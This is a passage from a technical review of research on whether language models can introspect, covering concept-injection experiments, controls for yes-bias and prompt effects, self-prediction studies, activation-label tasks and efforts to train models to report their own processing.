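The same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers had less effect. The models still answered "none" on 54–76% of trials when the gate heads were reset but the router heads, which select the position, had outputs from an injected run.

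To separate the two roles, the researchers started with an undisturbed run, then replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from an injection at one token and the router heads' outputs with those from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' token on 38–40% of trials and the gate heads' token on only 3–5%. The interventions show that gate heads influence whether the models report a change and that router heads influence where they say it is. The roles are not fully separate, since changing the router heads also alters how often the models report anything.

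Models locate some concepts more accurately than others. The easier concepts changed the keys read by the gate heads only 8–22% more than the harder ones did, but the heads' queries matched the direction of those changes 20–80% better. To be located, a disturbance therefore has to change the keys in a direction that the queries match. With random vectors of the same length, accuracy was only 0–7%, although Godet had expected them to work about as well as concepts.

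The task is quite different from ordinary self-report. The researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best, and the injected vectors were three to six times as long as the activations they altered. Llama often named a position when nothing had been injected, especially when the labels were in shuffled order.

Macar and colleagues, by contrast, found no individual attention head that mattered for detection, and switching off whole layers of attention had little effect. The timing of the injection probably explains much of this difference. In Lindsey's procedure, the vector is still present at the token where the answer begins, so the MLPs there can respond to it directly. In the ten-token task, it is present only at an earlier token, so attention heads have to bring the information forward. Researchers could check this by removing the vector before the question, as Kulveit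 did, and repeating Macar and colleagues' analysis. If the same gates still controlled the answer, the network would be using one mechanism to report both present and past disturbances.

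## Rival explanations of detection and the controls that test them

An injected vector affects everything the network computes after it, so a correct "yes, I detect an injected thought" may be a mere side effect of the disturbance. Researchers have suggested several ways this could happen and test each one by creating a situation where it would produce a wrong "yes".

### A general push towards "yes"

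Injection might make a model more inclined to say yes to any question, or make its answers so noisy that a firm "no" sometimes turns into a "yes". To check this, researchers inject the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer is no. Opus 4.1 passed this test in Lindsey's experiments, but Llama 3.1 8B failed it in experiments by Hahami and colleagues.

They measured different things, though. Lindsey counted answers, while Hahami and colleagues compared the scores behind the answers. *Introspection or entropy?*, a post about concept injection in open models, explains why this matters. If a model has to answer yes or no,

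*P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)),*

where *g* is the network's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". Suppose an injection adds 4 to *g* whatever the question. If *g* starts at −2 for the detection question, the chance of a "yes" rises from 12% to 88%. If it starts at −10 for "Is the Earth flat?", the chance rises from 0.005% to 0.25%, and an experimenter who only counts answers will miss the push.

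The post compared the shifts in *g* in 14 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. On average, injections shifted *g* only 0.013 further towards "yes" on the detection question than on the factual questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.16. But this difference varied greatly between models. It was 4.1 in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and −2.8 in a 32-billion-parameter one. Each figure also averages over seven depths and five strengths, which could hide an effect confined to a few layers.

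Injections seemed to weaken the models' preferences for both "yes" and "no". When the question was "Is the Earth round?", several models moved towards "no". Across questions, *g* generally moved towards zero, and it moved furthest where the original preference was strongest. A model that firmly denies injections would therefore say yes more often after any disturbance, just because it was less sure. The post also tested a reversed detection question, whether this was a control trial, and the results were inconsistent. Injections made Mistral 123B less likely to say it was a control trial, as they should, but made Qwen 14B more likely to say so.

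A simple loss of confidence does not easily explain the results of Kulveit and colleagues. With the plainest prompt, an injection shifted *g* by only about 0.4. When the prompt explained AI introspection, the model's "no" was less firm even without an injection, so a loss of confidence should have produced a smaller shift, but the shift was about 4.4. These estimates are rough because they come from probabilities averaged over concepts, though the difference is large. A push towards "yes" that depends on the prompt could still explain it.

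### Questions that resemble the real one

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) looked for a push of that kind by repeating Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts in two of the largest open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, 54% of Qwen's coherent answers and 32% of Llama's claimed a detection. There were no false alarms in 30 control trials with Qwen and 50 with Llama.

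Injection did little to make the models say "yes" to unrelated questions. Lederman and Mahowald asked twenty such questions 750 times each under injection. In each model, all but one of the questions it had originally answered "no" got a "yes" less than 3% of the time. The exception for Qwen was "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", which got a "yes" 23% of the time. Without injection, Qwen had wrongly said that household fires can destroy diamonds and that it could remember earlier conversations. Under injection, it said "yes" to these questions only about half the time, as the noise explanation would predict.

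The results changed when the false questions used the same setup as the real one. For example, the researchers told Qwen that on half of the trials they would give it the sensation of having hands, then asked whether it had hands it could feel. With a strong injection in layer 30, it said yes 29% of the time, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Both rates were lower than the detection rate at the same setting, but they suggest that an injected model will agree to many claims once an experimenter has presented them as possible.

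In another control, Lederman and Mahowald showed the model a transcript of the experiment with a different AI model and asked whether that other model had received an injection. When the first model had itself received an injection at any of many layers, it answered yes about the other model as often as about itself, though it had no evidence about the other. For injections at some earlier layers, it answered yes much more often about itself. They first interpreted this gap as evidence that the model had direct access to its own state.

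They later lost confidence in that interpretation because the question about the other model came with a much longer prompt. The question about the model itself also produced few "yes" answers when they put it in a similarly long prompt. A short question about another model produced many more, although often still fewer than the original question. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from the length of the prompt rather than from whose state the question is about.

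Still, Qwen reported injections more often than it agreed with the false claims, at least in layers 20 to 30. The researchers focused on these layers because this difference was large there, so the results probably show detection at its best.

### A way to start talking about the concept

A model injected with "bread" may claim a detection just to start talking about bread. Lindsey controlled for this by letting the model talk about any concept without claiming a detection, and the success rate barely changed.

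Lederman and Mahowald's results are stronger evidence against this explanation, because their models often claimed a detection and then talked about something else. Qwen named "apple" as the injected thought in 75% of its 4,733 wrong identifications. A model that said yes because it was inclined to talk about bread should have gone on to do so.

The timing also suggests that the "yes" and the concept have different sources. In many of Qwen's answers, the claim of detection was clear from the first token. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones came after about 15 words for injections in layer 20 and 43 for layer 35. When the researchers stopped injecting at the end of the question, Qwen claimed detections almost as often as before. But for injections in layer 50 or later, it mentioned the right concept much less often, so naming the concept depended heavily on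 the injection continuing while the model wrote.

*Introspection or entropy?* calls this effect concept leakage, and tests the "yes" separately by naming a concept in the question. A model might be asked whether it detected a thought about oceans when the injected concept was either "oceans" or something very different, such as "masquerades". None of the 14 models showed a significantly larger shift towards "yes" when the concepts matched. The "yes" therefore probably doesn't come from a wish to discuss the injected concept, since a model that wanted to discuss masquerades would have no reason to affirm a thought about oceans. But the result also suggests that these models could not tell which concept they had received.

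### Sensitivity to anything unusual

In Lindsey's experiment, the claims "a researcher injected something" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two claims by adding trials in which a prompt pushes the model towards a concept but no one alters its activations. The prompt consists of sentences such as "You are obsessed with sushi" and "Sushi is life", followed by the usual description of the experiment.

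With only Lindsey's two answers to choose from, three of the models reported an injection this often:

| Model | Nothing done | Concept injected | Concept pushed by the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 11% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 36% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 0% | 4% |

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern more clearly, with a fair number of hits and few false alarms on ordinary control trials. But they also often reported an injection when there was only a prompt.

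This isn't an entirely fair test, because the models had no way to say that the prompt was pushing them. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third answer. With one version of the instructions, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Pushed it with the prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

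After an injection, the model named the prompt as the cause about as often as the injection. With the other version of the instructions, it performed close to chance and favored "injection". Qwen3 32B mostly answered "nothing", Qwen2.5 72B almost always did, and Llama 3.1 8B spread its answers fairly evenly. Gemma also failed to distinguish the two kinds of intervention.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the models' success could come from a general sensitivity to irregularity. The table supports this only in part. Llama 3.1 70B reported that something had happened on 78% of injection trials but only 45% of prompt trials, compared with 34% when nothing had happened. The model may have been sensitive to injections in particular but unable to identify them, or the prompt may have been a weaker disturbance.

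The injection layer also matters. The researchers used the setting that gave each model its best score, and the best layer was always one of the first eight (layer 2 of 80 for Llama 3.1 70B). An injection that early is close to changing the input, so the network might well treat it much like text. Opus 4.1 did best with injections about two thirds of the way through, and this experiment provides less evidence about injections at that depth.

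Other results suggest that models do not respond to every irregularity. In one of Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, the model's reply to the instructions was "Bread." instead of "Ok." Despite this odd reply in its own side of the conversation, neither model ever reported an injection when there was none. In Lindsey's experiments and others described earlier, random vectors produced far fewer reports than concept vectors. The models seem to detect something narrower than irregularity in general, but less specific than an injection.

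### Detection without content

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that a model can detect that something has happened without being able to identify what. Even at the best layers, Qwen named the right concept in only 14% of coherent answers and Llama in 13%.

"Apple" was the most common wrong guess in both models, though it made up only 21% of Llama's wrong guesses. Qwen is generally prone to producing the word. It gives "apple" a probability of 97% when prompted to "Name a word", though only 2% when prompted to "Pick a random word". Llama gives "apple" a probability of only 0.01% when asked to name a word, and nobody has explained why it also guesses "apple". Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. They look like default words a model produces when it has no information about the injected concept.

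The researchers also cite the lack of connection between wrong guesses and the injected concept as evidence, but their grading made this almost inevitable. They told the grading model to accept anything in the same area of meaning, such as "weather" for "lightning", and to mark a guess wrong only if it was clearly unrelated. A partial sense of the concept would therefore have counted as success. The large share of "apple" guesses is better evidence, because a model with even a vague idea of the concept should not give the same answer so often.

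Putting the concept in the transcript helped both models name it more than it helped them detect the injection, at every layer. When the model's first reply was "Bread." and the researchers then injected "bread", Qwen's rate of correct identification rose by up to 18 percentage points, while its detection rate rose by at most 11. This fits the conclusion that models detect the disturbance internally and then find a concept by other means, including from the visible text.

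The detection rate still varies widely with the injected concept, and the features that Macar and colleagues found in Gemma respond to particular directions. The network can therefore be sensitive to the content of an injection even when the model cannot report that content. Lederman and Mahowald compare their models to the people Nisbett and Wilson described, who can detect something but invent a story about what it was.

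### Trained denials and Shiller's review

Most of these rival explanations would make a model look better at detection than it is, but training a model to deny that it has thoughts makes it look worse. Lederman and Mahowald left garbled answers out of their detection rates but kept answers in which the model denied having mental states. A model that says it is only a program and has no thoughts to detect therefore scores the same as one that detected nothing.

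When the models answered "no" despite an injection, the logit lens often showed the odds of "yes" in the middle layers at 10 to 1,000 times their level on control trials. The last layers then suppressed this signal. The odds of "yes" did not rise similarly for the unrelated questions. As the previous section described, removing the direction that drives refusals in Gemma increased both hits and false alarms. Differences in how readily models deny having thoughts can therefore be mistaken for differences in how well they detect injections.

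Shiller's review, published in December 2026 with code from Eleos AI Research, which studies the possible welfare of AI systems, examined how such denials relate to accurate answers. He reproduced existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested how much the alternatives could explain without introspection. He concludes that complicating factors account for much of the apparent introspection and generally weaken the case for it, but he considers the question open.

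Shiller's conclusion depends partly on his assumption that we should not expect current training to produce introspection, a view that *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* defends. Given that assumption, an alternative that explains most of the results is a good reason to reject introspection. Someone who thinks training is likely to produce introspection would want the alternatives to explain the remaining results as well.

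Lederman and Mahowald are more favorable than Singh and colleagues, tentatively concluding that open models can introspect. Part of the disagreement is over the definition of introspection. Lederman and Mahowald count an internal ability to detect a disturbance, even if the model cannot identify it, while Singh and colleagues require the network to represent its own state.

### From open models to Claude

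The best results in open models are hard to explain only by a bias towards answering "yes". Qwen3 235B reported injections more often than it agreed with closely matched false claims. Models from about a billion parameters up to Gemma 3 27B picked out the sentence with the injection, in tests that did not ask for a "yes". Llama 3.1 8B failed the yes-or-no test but could still say which of two injections was stronger. However, sensitivity to certain kinds of disturbance would explain all these results, even if the models did not know what the injected concept was.

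Findings from open models may not hold for Claude. Opus 4 and 4.1 did clearly better than the other Claude models Lindsey tested, and open models differ so much from one another that results from Llama 3.1 70B don't reliably predict even those from Qwen2.5 72B. Outside researchers cannot settle this by experiment because Anthropic does not give them access to Claude's activations.

The open models show that Lindsey's pattern of results is not enough to establish introspection. Singh and colleagues point out that by his measure, Llama 3.1 70B would be substantially better at introspection than the Claude model he tested, yet it could not reliably tell an injection from a prompt. Anthropic could give Claude the same choice, with injections in the layers where it detects them best. It could also compare the scores behind Claude's answers on closely matched false questions. Shiller argues that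 researchers with access to models like Claude now have to show that these models differ from the open ones. This seems right to the extent that open models produce the same pattern for reasons other than introspection.

### A rule that would pass every test

Singh and colleagues argue that even if Claude passed all of these tests perfectly, that wouldn't show that it represents its own states. They illustrate this with a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a vector grows too long.

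Such a rule could work extremely well. If an experimenter adds a vector *v* at right angles to the original vector *h*, the new length is

*|h + v| = √(|h|² + |v|²).*

If *v* is as long as *h*, the result is about 41% longer than *h*. If lengths normally vary by no more than 10% and the threshold is 20% above the usual length, the rule will catch every injection of this kind and never give a false alarm. It will not produce the claim that penguins live at the North Pole. A prompt about sushi will not trigger it unless the prompt lengthens the vectors. With small additions, the rule could identify which sentence contains the longest vector, or which of two injections was stronger.

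The rule has privileged access, since a person who sees only the text cannot measure the vectors. Its report is also grounded, at least as a claim that something changed, because the change causes the report. But nothing in the rule represents the vector as a state of the system, or as altered. Singh and colleagues compare the rule to the metal strip in a thermostat, which bends as the room warms. We can explain its bending without supposing that the strip represents the temperature to anything.

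Language models probably don't use this exact rule, because they detect concept vectors much more easily than random vectors of the same length. But a rule that responds to certain directions rather than length would raise the same problem. The features in Gemma that respond to an injection and switch off the default "no" could implement such a rule.

Singh and colleagues would look at what else the network does with the signal, though they do not offer a decisive test, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. In Gemma, for example, researchers could disturb the network while it answers an ordinary question and see whether the same features make it hedge or check its answer. If the features did, the network would be using the signal as information about how reliable its own processing is, which a rule that only prints a sentence does not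 do.

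## Testing reports about states that nobody planted

An experimenter who plants a state can change what happens inside the network while keeping the text fixed. In ordinary use, the state changes only when the text does, because a network that processes the same tokens twice computes the same activations. Only the sampling of tokens is random, and each sampled token becomes part of the text. So if a model correctly reports a state that nobody planted, it may have inferred that state from the text.

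Researchers measure a state that occurs on its own, ask the model about it, and compare the model's accuracy with that of an outside predictor given the same text. The predictor may be a fixed rule, another language model, or a linear probe fitted to the input embeddings.

### When 80% accuracy is evidence

Suppose a model continues 100 number sequences with one number each. In separate conversations, an experimenter asks the model whether the number it would give for each sequence is even or odd, and the model answers correctly 80 times.

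| The model's numbers | Model's score | Outsider's best score | Evidence of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 even, 20 odd | 80 | 80, by always guessing "even" | little |
| 50 even, 50 odd, following obvious rules | 80 | 80, by applying the rules | little |
| 50 even, 50 odd, following no obvious rule | 80 | 55 | good |

A model can also have access that its total score doesn't show. In the first row, suppose the model answered "odd" for 20 sequences and was right about 10 of them. A rule that always guesses "even" would have scored just as well, but the model's "odd" answers still carried information, because half of them were right when only 20% of all its numbers were odd.

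How convincing the third row is depends on how good the outsider is, because a better one might also score 80. Much of the disagreement in this area is about whether researchers chose a good enough outsider.

### A setting the network never receives

Sampling temperature, the case that Comșa and Shanahan used to illustrate their definition of introspection, is a state that a model can know about only through text. The program applies the temperature *T* after the network has finished computing its score for each token:

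*P(token) ∝ e^(score / T).*

If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the program draws the first 98% of the time at a temperature *T* of 0.5 and 79% of the time at 1.5. The network never receives *T*, so the only evidence of its value is in the tokens drawn.

The Gemini transcripts fit this. When Comșa and Shanahan simply asked Gemini to estimate its sampling temperature, it usually replied that it didn't have one. When told that it did, it answered correctly at a low temperature but gave a rambling denial at a high one. In their examples, it answered correctly at both temperatures only after writing a sentence about elephants, which gave it some of its own text to judge.

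In the rerun by Song and colleagues, the models' answers depended on the sentence's topic as well as its style. Three of the four models answered HIGH more often after writing about unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*) than about elephants. Even when the researchers used only sentences written at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5, the models did no better than chance, whether they were judging themselves or one another. One short sentence probably contains too little information to identify the temperature, since the model would usually pick the more likely token at either setting. These results are a good reason not to trust what models say about their temperature, but they provide little evidence about states inside the network.

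### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, introduced the comparison between models that most later work builds on. They gave a model a prompt and asked about a property of the answer it would give, such as its second character or whether it would favor the more wealth-seeking option. They checked the model's prediction by running it on the prompt itself. They didn't ask for the whole answer because a model could produce it without predicting anything, by ignoring the words "Suppose you were asked" and responding to the prompt. The model had to reply without first reasoning in writing.

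Without extra training, the models did about as well as a rule that always gives the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior. They also trained other models, the outsiders, on the same number of examples of that model's behavior. They tested all the models on kinds of prompt that had not appeared in training.

| Whose answers | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
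|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, so the advantage can't come from one model being more capable. Giving the other model more examples didn't close the gap either, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2%.

The models had also learned something about how likely their answers were. A model that names "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10% should predict an "a" as the second letter 70% of the time. On a test with animal names, training reduced Llama's average error in predicting such proportions from 23.0 to 8.7, but the outsider's error was still 21.3. The training examples included only the most likely answer, so they did not contain these proportions directly.

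In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without further training it to predict its own behavior. On prompts where its behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7%. A model that had only memorized facts about itself should have kept predicting the old behavior.

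Llama did not have this advantage when predicting whether hints or follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" would sway its answer. It was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behavior, scored 76.5%. Llama's accuracy alone is therefore not good evidence that it has access to its own processing.

### Simulating an answer instead of observing a state

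Binder and colleagues suggest that their models predict an answer by computing it internally. Suppose a model is asked what the second character of its response to "Near the summits of Mount" would be. Its middle layers might compute "Fuji", just as they would when completing the sentence, and later layers might then extract the "u". The experiments with the Jacobian lens showed that networks can use an unstated intermediate result in this way, as when one used "spider" to produce a number of legs.

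A person can do much the same. If you ask someone what they would order at a restaurant, they can look at the menu and choose. They will usually predict their order better than a stranger would, but they have not observed anything about how they choose.

Simulation would explain several of the results. If training changes how a model answers, it changes the simulated answer too, so the model's predictions follow its new behavior. A simulation has to fit into the computation before the first token of the reply, which would explain why the models failed to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a response. However, Binder and colleagues did not look inside the networks to check whether the models were simulating their answers.

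Singh and colleagues accept that a simulation would give a model privileged access, but they point out that the simulation needs no representation of the model's own states. The report "I would say Fuji" can still be grounded, because the disposition it describes produced it. A report like "I focused on the word 'Mount'" can't be grounded this way, because recomputing an answer doesn't produce a description of how the network reached it.

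To tell whether a model is observing a past state or simulating it, an experimenter needs a state that the network would not reproduce by running again. Lindsey's experiment with prefilled words had such a state, because the model's answer depended on an earlier injection that was not in the text.

### Outsiders that are nearly the same model

GPT-4o and Llama differ in their training data, design and behavior. A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so it might predict itself better even without special access to its own processing. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore included much more similar models among the 21 open models they compared, including some that differed only in the random values with which training began.

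They studied knowledge of grammar, because researchers can measure it directly. For two sentences that differ slightly, one grammatical and one not, they calculated

*direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2),*

where *P* is the probability the network gives to the whole sentence. They also asked questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and calculated a preference from the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". If a model's answers draw on its own sentence probabilities, they should match those probabilities better than they match a near-twin's.

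The models had no extra advantage in predicting their own preferences. Across 294 pairs on which the models disagreed enough to be informative, a model's answers correlated only weakly even with its own direct preferences, never above 0.25. Models that were more similar predicted each other better, but after adjustment for similarity, a model's answers matched its own preferences slightly less well than expected. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a passage, gave the same result. It included nonsense and random strings of words, for which there was no right answer that could lead two models to agree.

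Song and colleagues think that similarity may also explain part of Binder and colleagues' result. Testing each pair of models in both directions rules out a difference in ability as the explanation, but not similarity. A better comparison model for Llama would be another Llama trained from different random starting values. Even then, only prompts on which the two behave differently would be informative, since the second model could usually predict the first one's answer by simulating its own.

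The negative result is limited because the questions were about English, and a model can answer those from what it learned about grammar in training, without drawing on its own probabilities. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against treating such answers as a readout of the probabilities, but weaker evidence about how models answer questions about themselves. Song and colleagues also did not train their models to predict themselves, and Binder's models had needed that training.

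### Introspect-Bench and its proposed mechanism

*Me, Myself, and π* reports an advantage in self-prediction without any such training. Its benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks, in which a model must

- predict a particular word of its own answer to a question, such as the second;
- predict what odds it would give two options in an ethical dilemma after reasoning step by step;
- work out which of several similar questions led to a response it wrote;
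- write clues to a secret word for a fresh copy of itself to guess.

Models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, with a *p*-value of 0.021. But the other models were a weaker comparison than those in Binder and colleagues' study, because nobody had trained them on the target's behavior, and the analysis did not adjust for similarity between models. Two of the tasks also favor self-prediction for uninteresting reasons. A model can predict its own first word just by starting to answer, but another model that starts to answer will produce its own first word instead of the target's. On the task of guessing clues, a copy of the model may do well because it associates the same words, and nearly every model scored above 90% anyway.

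The result on ethical dilemmas looks more impressive. The benchmark contains 196 dilemmas on which three other models disagreed. GPT-5.2's predictions of its odds after reasoning were closer to the real ones than the odds it gave when it had to answer immediately. *Me, Myself, and π* measured closeness with

*KL = Σ p ln(p / q),*

where *p* stands for the odds after reasoning and *q* for the prediction or the immediate answer. This measure heavily penalises overconfidence. If reasoning leads to odds of 60–40, an immediate answer of 95–5 scores 0.56, while a prediction of 70–30 scores 0.02, and lower is better. A model that expected only that reasoning would make it less certain could therefore improve its score without knowing where the reasoning would lead. Comparing its predictions with another model's, dilemma by dilemma, would help to rule this out.

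The paper also proposes a mechanism called attention diffusion. In Qwen3-32B, the options favored under the prediction prompt and the immediate-answer prompt began to differ at layer 60, where attention from the last token was more spread out under the prediction prompt. Copying the attention pattern from the prediction run into the immediate-answer run accounted for 23.9% of the shift between the options.

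So attention contributes to the difference, but about three quarters of that difference must have other causes. The prediction prompt is also longer, and extra tokens alone can spread attention. And a network that attends to more of a dilemma may answer more cautiously without representing anything about its own policy.

### Labels made from a model's own activations

A more direct approach is to ask about the activations themselves. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted neurofeedback, in which people see a score based on their brain activity and try to change it. Their reporting task works like this:

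1. The network reads a sentence describing good or bad conduct, for example "I told my baby I loved her when she cried".
2. The experimenter averages the residual-stream vectors in one layer over the sentence's tokens, giving *h*, and computes *w·h* for a chosen direction *w*.
3. The sentence gets the label 1 if the result is high and 0 if it is low.
4. The model sees many sentences with their labels, then has to give the label of a new one.

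Ji-An and colleagues didn't tell the model what the labels meant. They used one direction from a probe trained to separate moral from immoral conduct, and several principal components, which are the directions along which the activations vary most. Llama 3.1 8B improved as it saw more examples and did best with the moral direction. Among the principal components, it did better with those that accounted for more of the variation. It fell well short of an ideal observer using the activations directly, and the researchers concluded that models can monitor a small part of their activations.

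Someone without access to the network's activations could also learn many of these labels by reading the sentences, for example by noticing that those labelled 0 describe cruelty. Singh and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they shuffled the moral labels before training the probe, so the resulting direction still belonged to the network's activations but no longer corresponded to morality. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label. Second, for the principal components, they trained probes on the input embeddings alone, using as many examples as the model was given. These probes did as well as the model or better.

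The probe results do more damage to the claim that models have access to their own activations. A model could fail on the shuffled direction because that direction captures little of the variation in its activations, which Ji-An and colleagues had already found makes a direction harder to report. The model might still have access to directions that capture more of the variation. But if a probe given only the words can match the model on those directions, the model's success on them isn't evidence of access.

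Ji-An and colleagues also asked models to write sentences that would produce a given label, and the models often could. Singh and colleagues reply that a model could do this just by writing about kind or cruel behavior. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) also attributes such effects at least partly to models matching patterns in the examples. When the researchers fixed the sentence so that models could not choose the words, three of the ten models still showed small but significant control. The text is harder to use as an explanation for that result, but the test measured whether models could change their activations, not whether they could report them.

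### Competing answers inside the network

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, asked models about a conflict between what they had learned in training and a claim in the prompt. For example, a prompt might say that, according to the BBC, the capital of France is New York, and then ask for the capital of France. While the model reasons, its activations may represent both Paris and New York.

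To measure how strongly they represent Paris, the researchers took a vector from the network and inserted it into a separate run on the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x", in place of the "x". If the model then wrote about Paris, they counted the vector as representing Paris. They repeated this for every layer and every token of the reasoning:

*dominance of Paris = vectors that produced "Paris" / all vectors tested.*

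The measure captures something that affects the network's output, since amplifying one of the competing answers changed the final answer in the intended direction 67–85% of the time. The researchers sorted the dominance scores into three groups and asked the models to predict the group from labelled examples. They took the models' success as evidence that models monitor their own beliefs.

Singh and colleagues again built outside predictors with no access to the model's processing. These probes received only the input embeddings of two names, either the subject and the false answer ("France" and "Rome") or the true and false answers ("Paris" and "Rome"). Random guessing among three groups would be right 33% of the time.

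| Model and answer measured | Model's accuracy | Probe with subject and false answer | Probe with true and false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, true answer | 46% | 50% | 49% |
| Llama 3 70B, false answer | 54% | 55% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, true answer | 48% | 57% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, false answer | 42% | 50% | 48% |

The probes had no information that there was a conflict. Singh and colleagues suspect that they picked up how common the names are, since a network's fact about an obscure place may be easier to override than one about Paris. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, which could draw on several hundred examples while the models learned from 30. But it shows that a model could do this well by judging the names.

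When Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also injected a vector for the false answer, the models predicted higher dominance for that answer and lower dominance for the true one. This shows that activations affect the report, but an injected "Rome" would also affect a judgment about the name "Rome". According to Rubin and colleagues' summary, Tang and colleagues found a similar problem, where models reported an internal signal accurately by relying on other information that correlated with it. Training on interventions reduced this reliance.

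### Ratings from 0 to 9

The studies so far used forced choices or labels learned from examples. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, instead asked small models to rate themselves, as psychologists often ask people to do. They had a model hold 40 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user on everyday topics such as meal planning. After each turn, they asked it to rate its wellbeing, interest, focus or impulsivity from 0 to 9. They asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation, so the model's input never included its earlier ratings.

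For comparison, the researchers trained probes on contrasting pairs such as "happy" and "sad" and applied them to the activations from the model's last reply, before the question appeared. They treat the probe directions as "emotive states" in a functional sense and take no position on whether the model feels anything.

The ratings themselves were nearly useless, because the model kept giving the same one or few numbers. The probabilities behind them were more informative. Martorell and Bianchi calculated

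*expected rating = 0·P(0) + 1·P(1) + … + 9·P(9).*

If a model gives "7" a probability of 90% and "8" a probability of 10%, its expected rating is 7.1. If those probabilities change to 55% and 45%, the expected rating rises to 7.45. The most likely answer is "7" in both cases, so the user sees no difference.

In Llama 3.2 3B, the expected ratings rose and fell with the probe's measurements, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.76 depending on the concept. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe explained up to about 93% of the variation in the ratings. The pattern appeared only partly in other model families.

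These correlations alone do not show that the model has access to its internal states. The probe measures activations from a reply that the model can reread, and a cheerful reply could produce both a high probe reading and a high rating. Comparing the model's ratings with those of another model that reads the same conversation would help show how much the activations add beyond the text.

Martorell and Bianchi also changed the activations along each probe's direction, and the ratings moved as they expected, so the ratings depend on more than the words. But causal bypassing is again a problem, because a vector for "happy" might make high numbers more likely whatever the question. A simple control would be to ask the model to rate how happy the user is. If that rating rose just as much, the vector would be changing answers about happiness in general, and the model's higher rating of its own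 wellbeing would not be evidence that it was reporting on itself.

The ratings of focus are the closest to reports about attention, but the probe for focus uses a direction associated with being focused and does not measure which words the network's attention heads draw on. A model's ratings could therefore match the probe perfectly even if the model was wrong about what it had focused on.

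## Training models to report on their own processing

Most of the models described so far had no training in describing themselves, which might explain some of their failures. Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, proposed training a model on questions about itself whose answers developers can check, such as whether it knows the answer to a trivia question or which part of its input most influenced a reply. Developers would then ask it about things they cannot check, such as whether it has desires.

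The plan depends on training carrying over from one kind of question to another. Perez and Long suggest testing this by holding back whole categories of checkable questions from training. If a model trained to report its uncertainty can also report which features it computes, we have more reason to trust its answers to questions nobody can check. They also suggest training a control model on similar questions that aren't about itself. For example, the first model is trained to answer "What is your average accuracy on SAT math questions?" and the control "What is the average accuracy on SAT math questions?" If both models then give the same answers about desires, the training in self-report has added nothing.

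Later studies have each tried part of this plan. They differ in what they trained, what they held out for testing, and how far the training generalized.

### Stating the weights behind a choice

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini preferences that nobody could guess. They assigned each of 100 characters one kind of choice, so that Macbeth always chose between condos and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, and each character preferred the option with the higher

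*score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅,*

where each *x* is the value of an attribute on a common scale and each *w* is a random weight between −100 and 100. Suppose Macbeth's weights are 60 for ceiling height and −40 for floor space, and two condos differ only in these. A condo with values of 0.5 and 0.1 scores 26 on them and beats a condo with values of 0.9 and 0.8, which scores 22.

The models learned from 50 choices per character and never saw the weights. Plunkett and colleagues then had the models make new choices and used those choices to estimate the weights the models were applying. In separate conversations, they asked the models to consider a choice and state the weights without giving a decision, so the models had no choices of their own to look back at. Finally, they trained the models to state the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half.

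| Correlation between stated and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, guessing the new weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After practice in stating weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences nobody had taught, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Preferences nobody had taught, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first row shows that common sense barely helped with the random weights, so the models must have acquired information about those weights while learning to choose.

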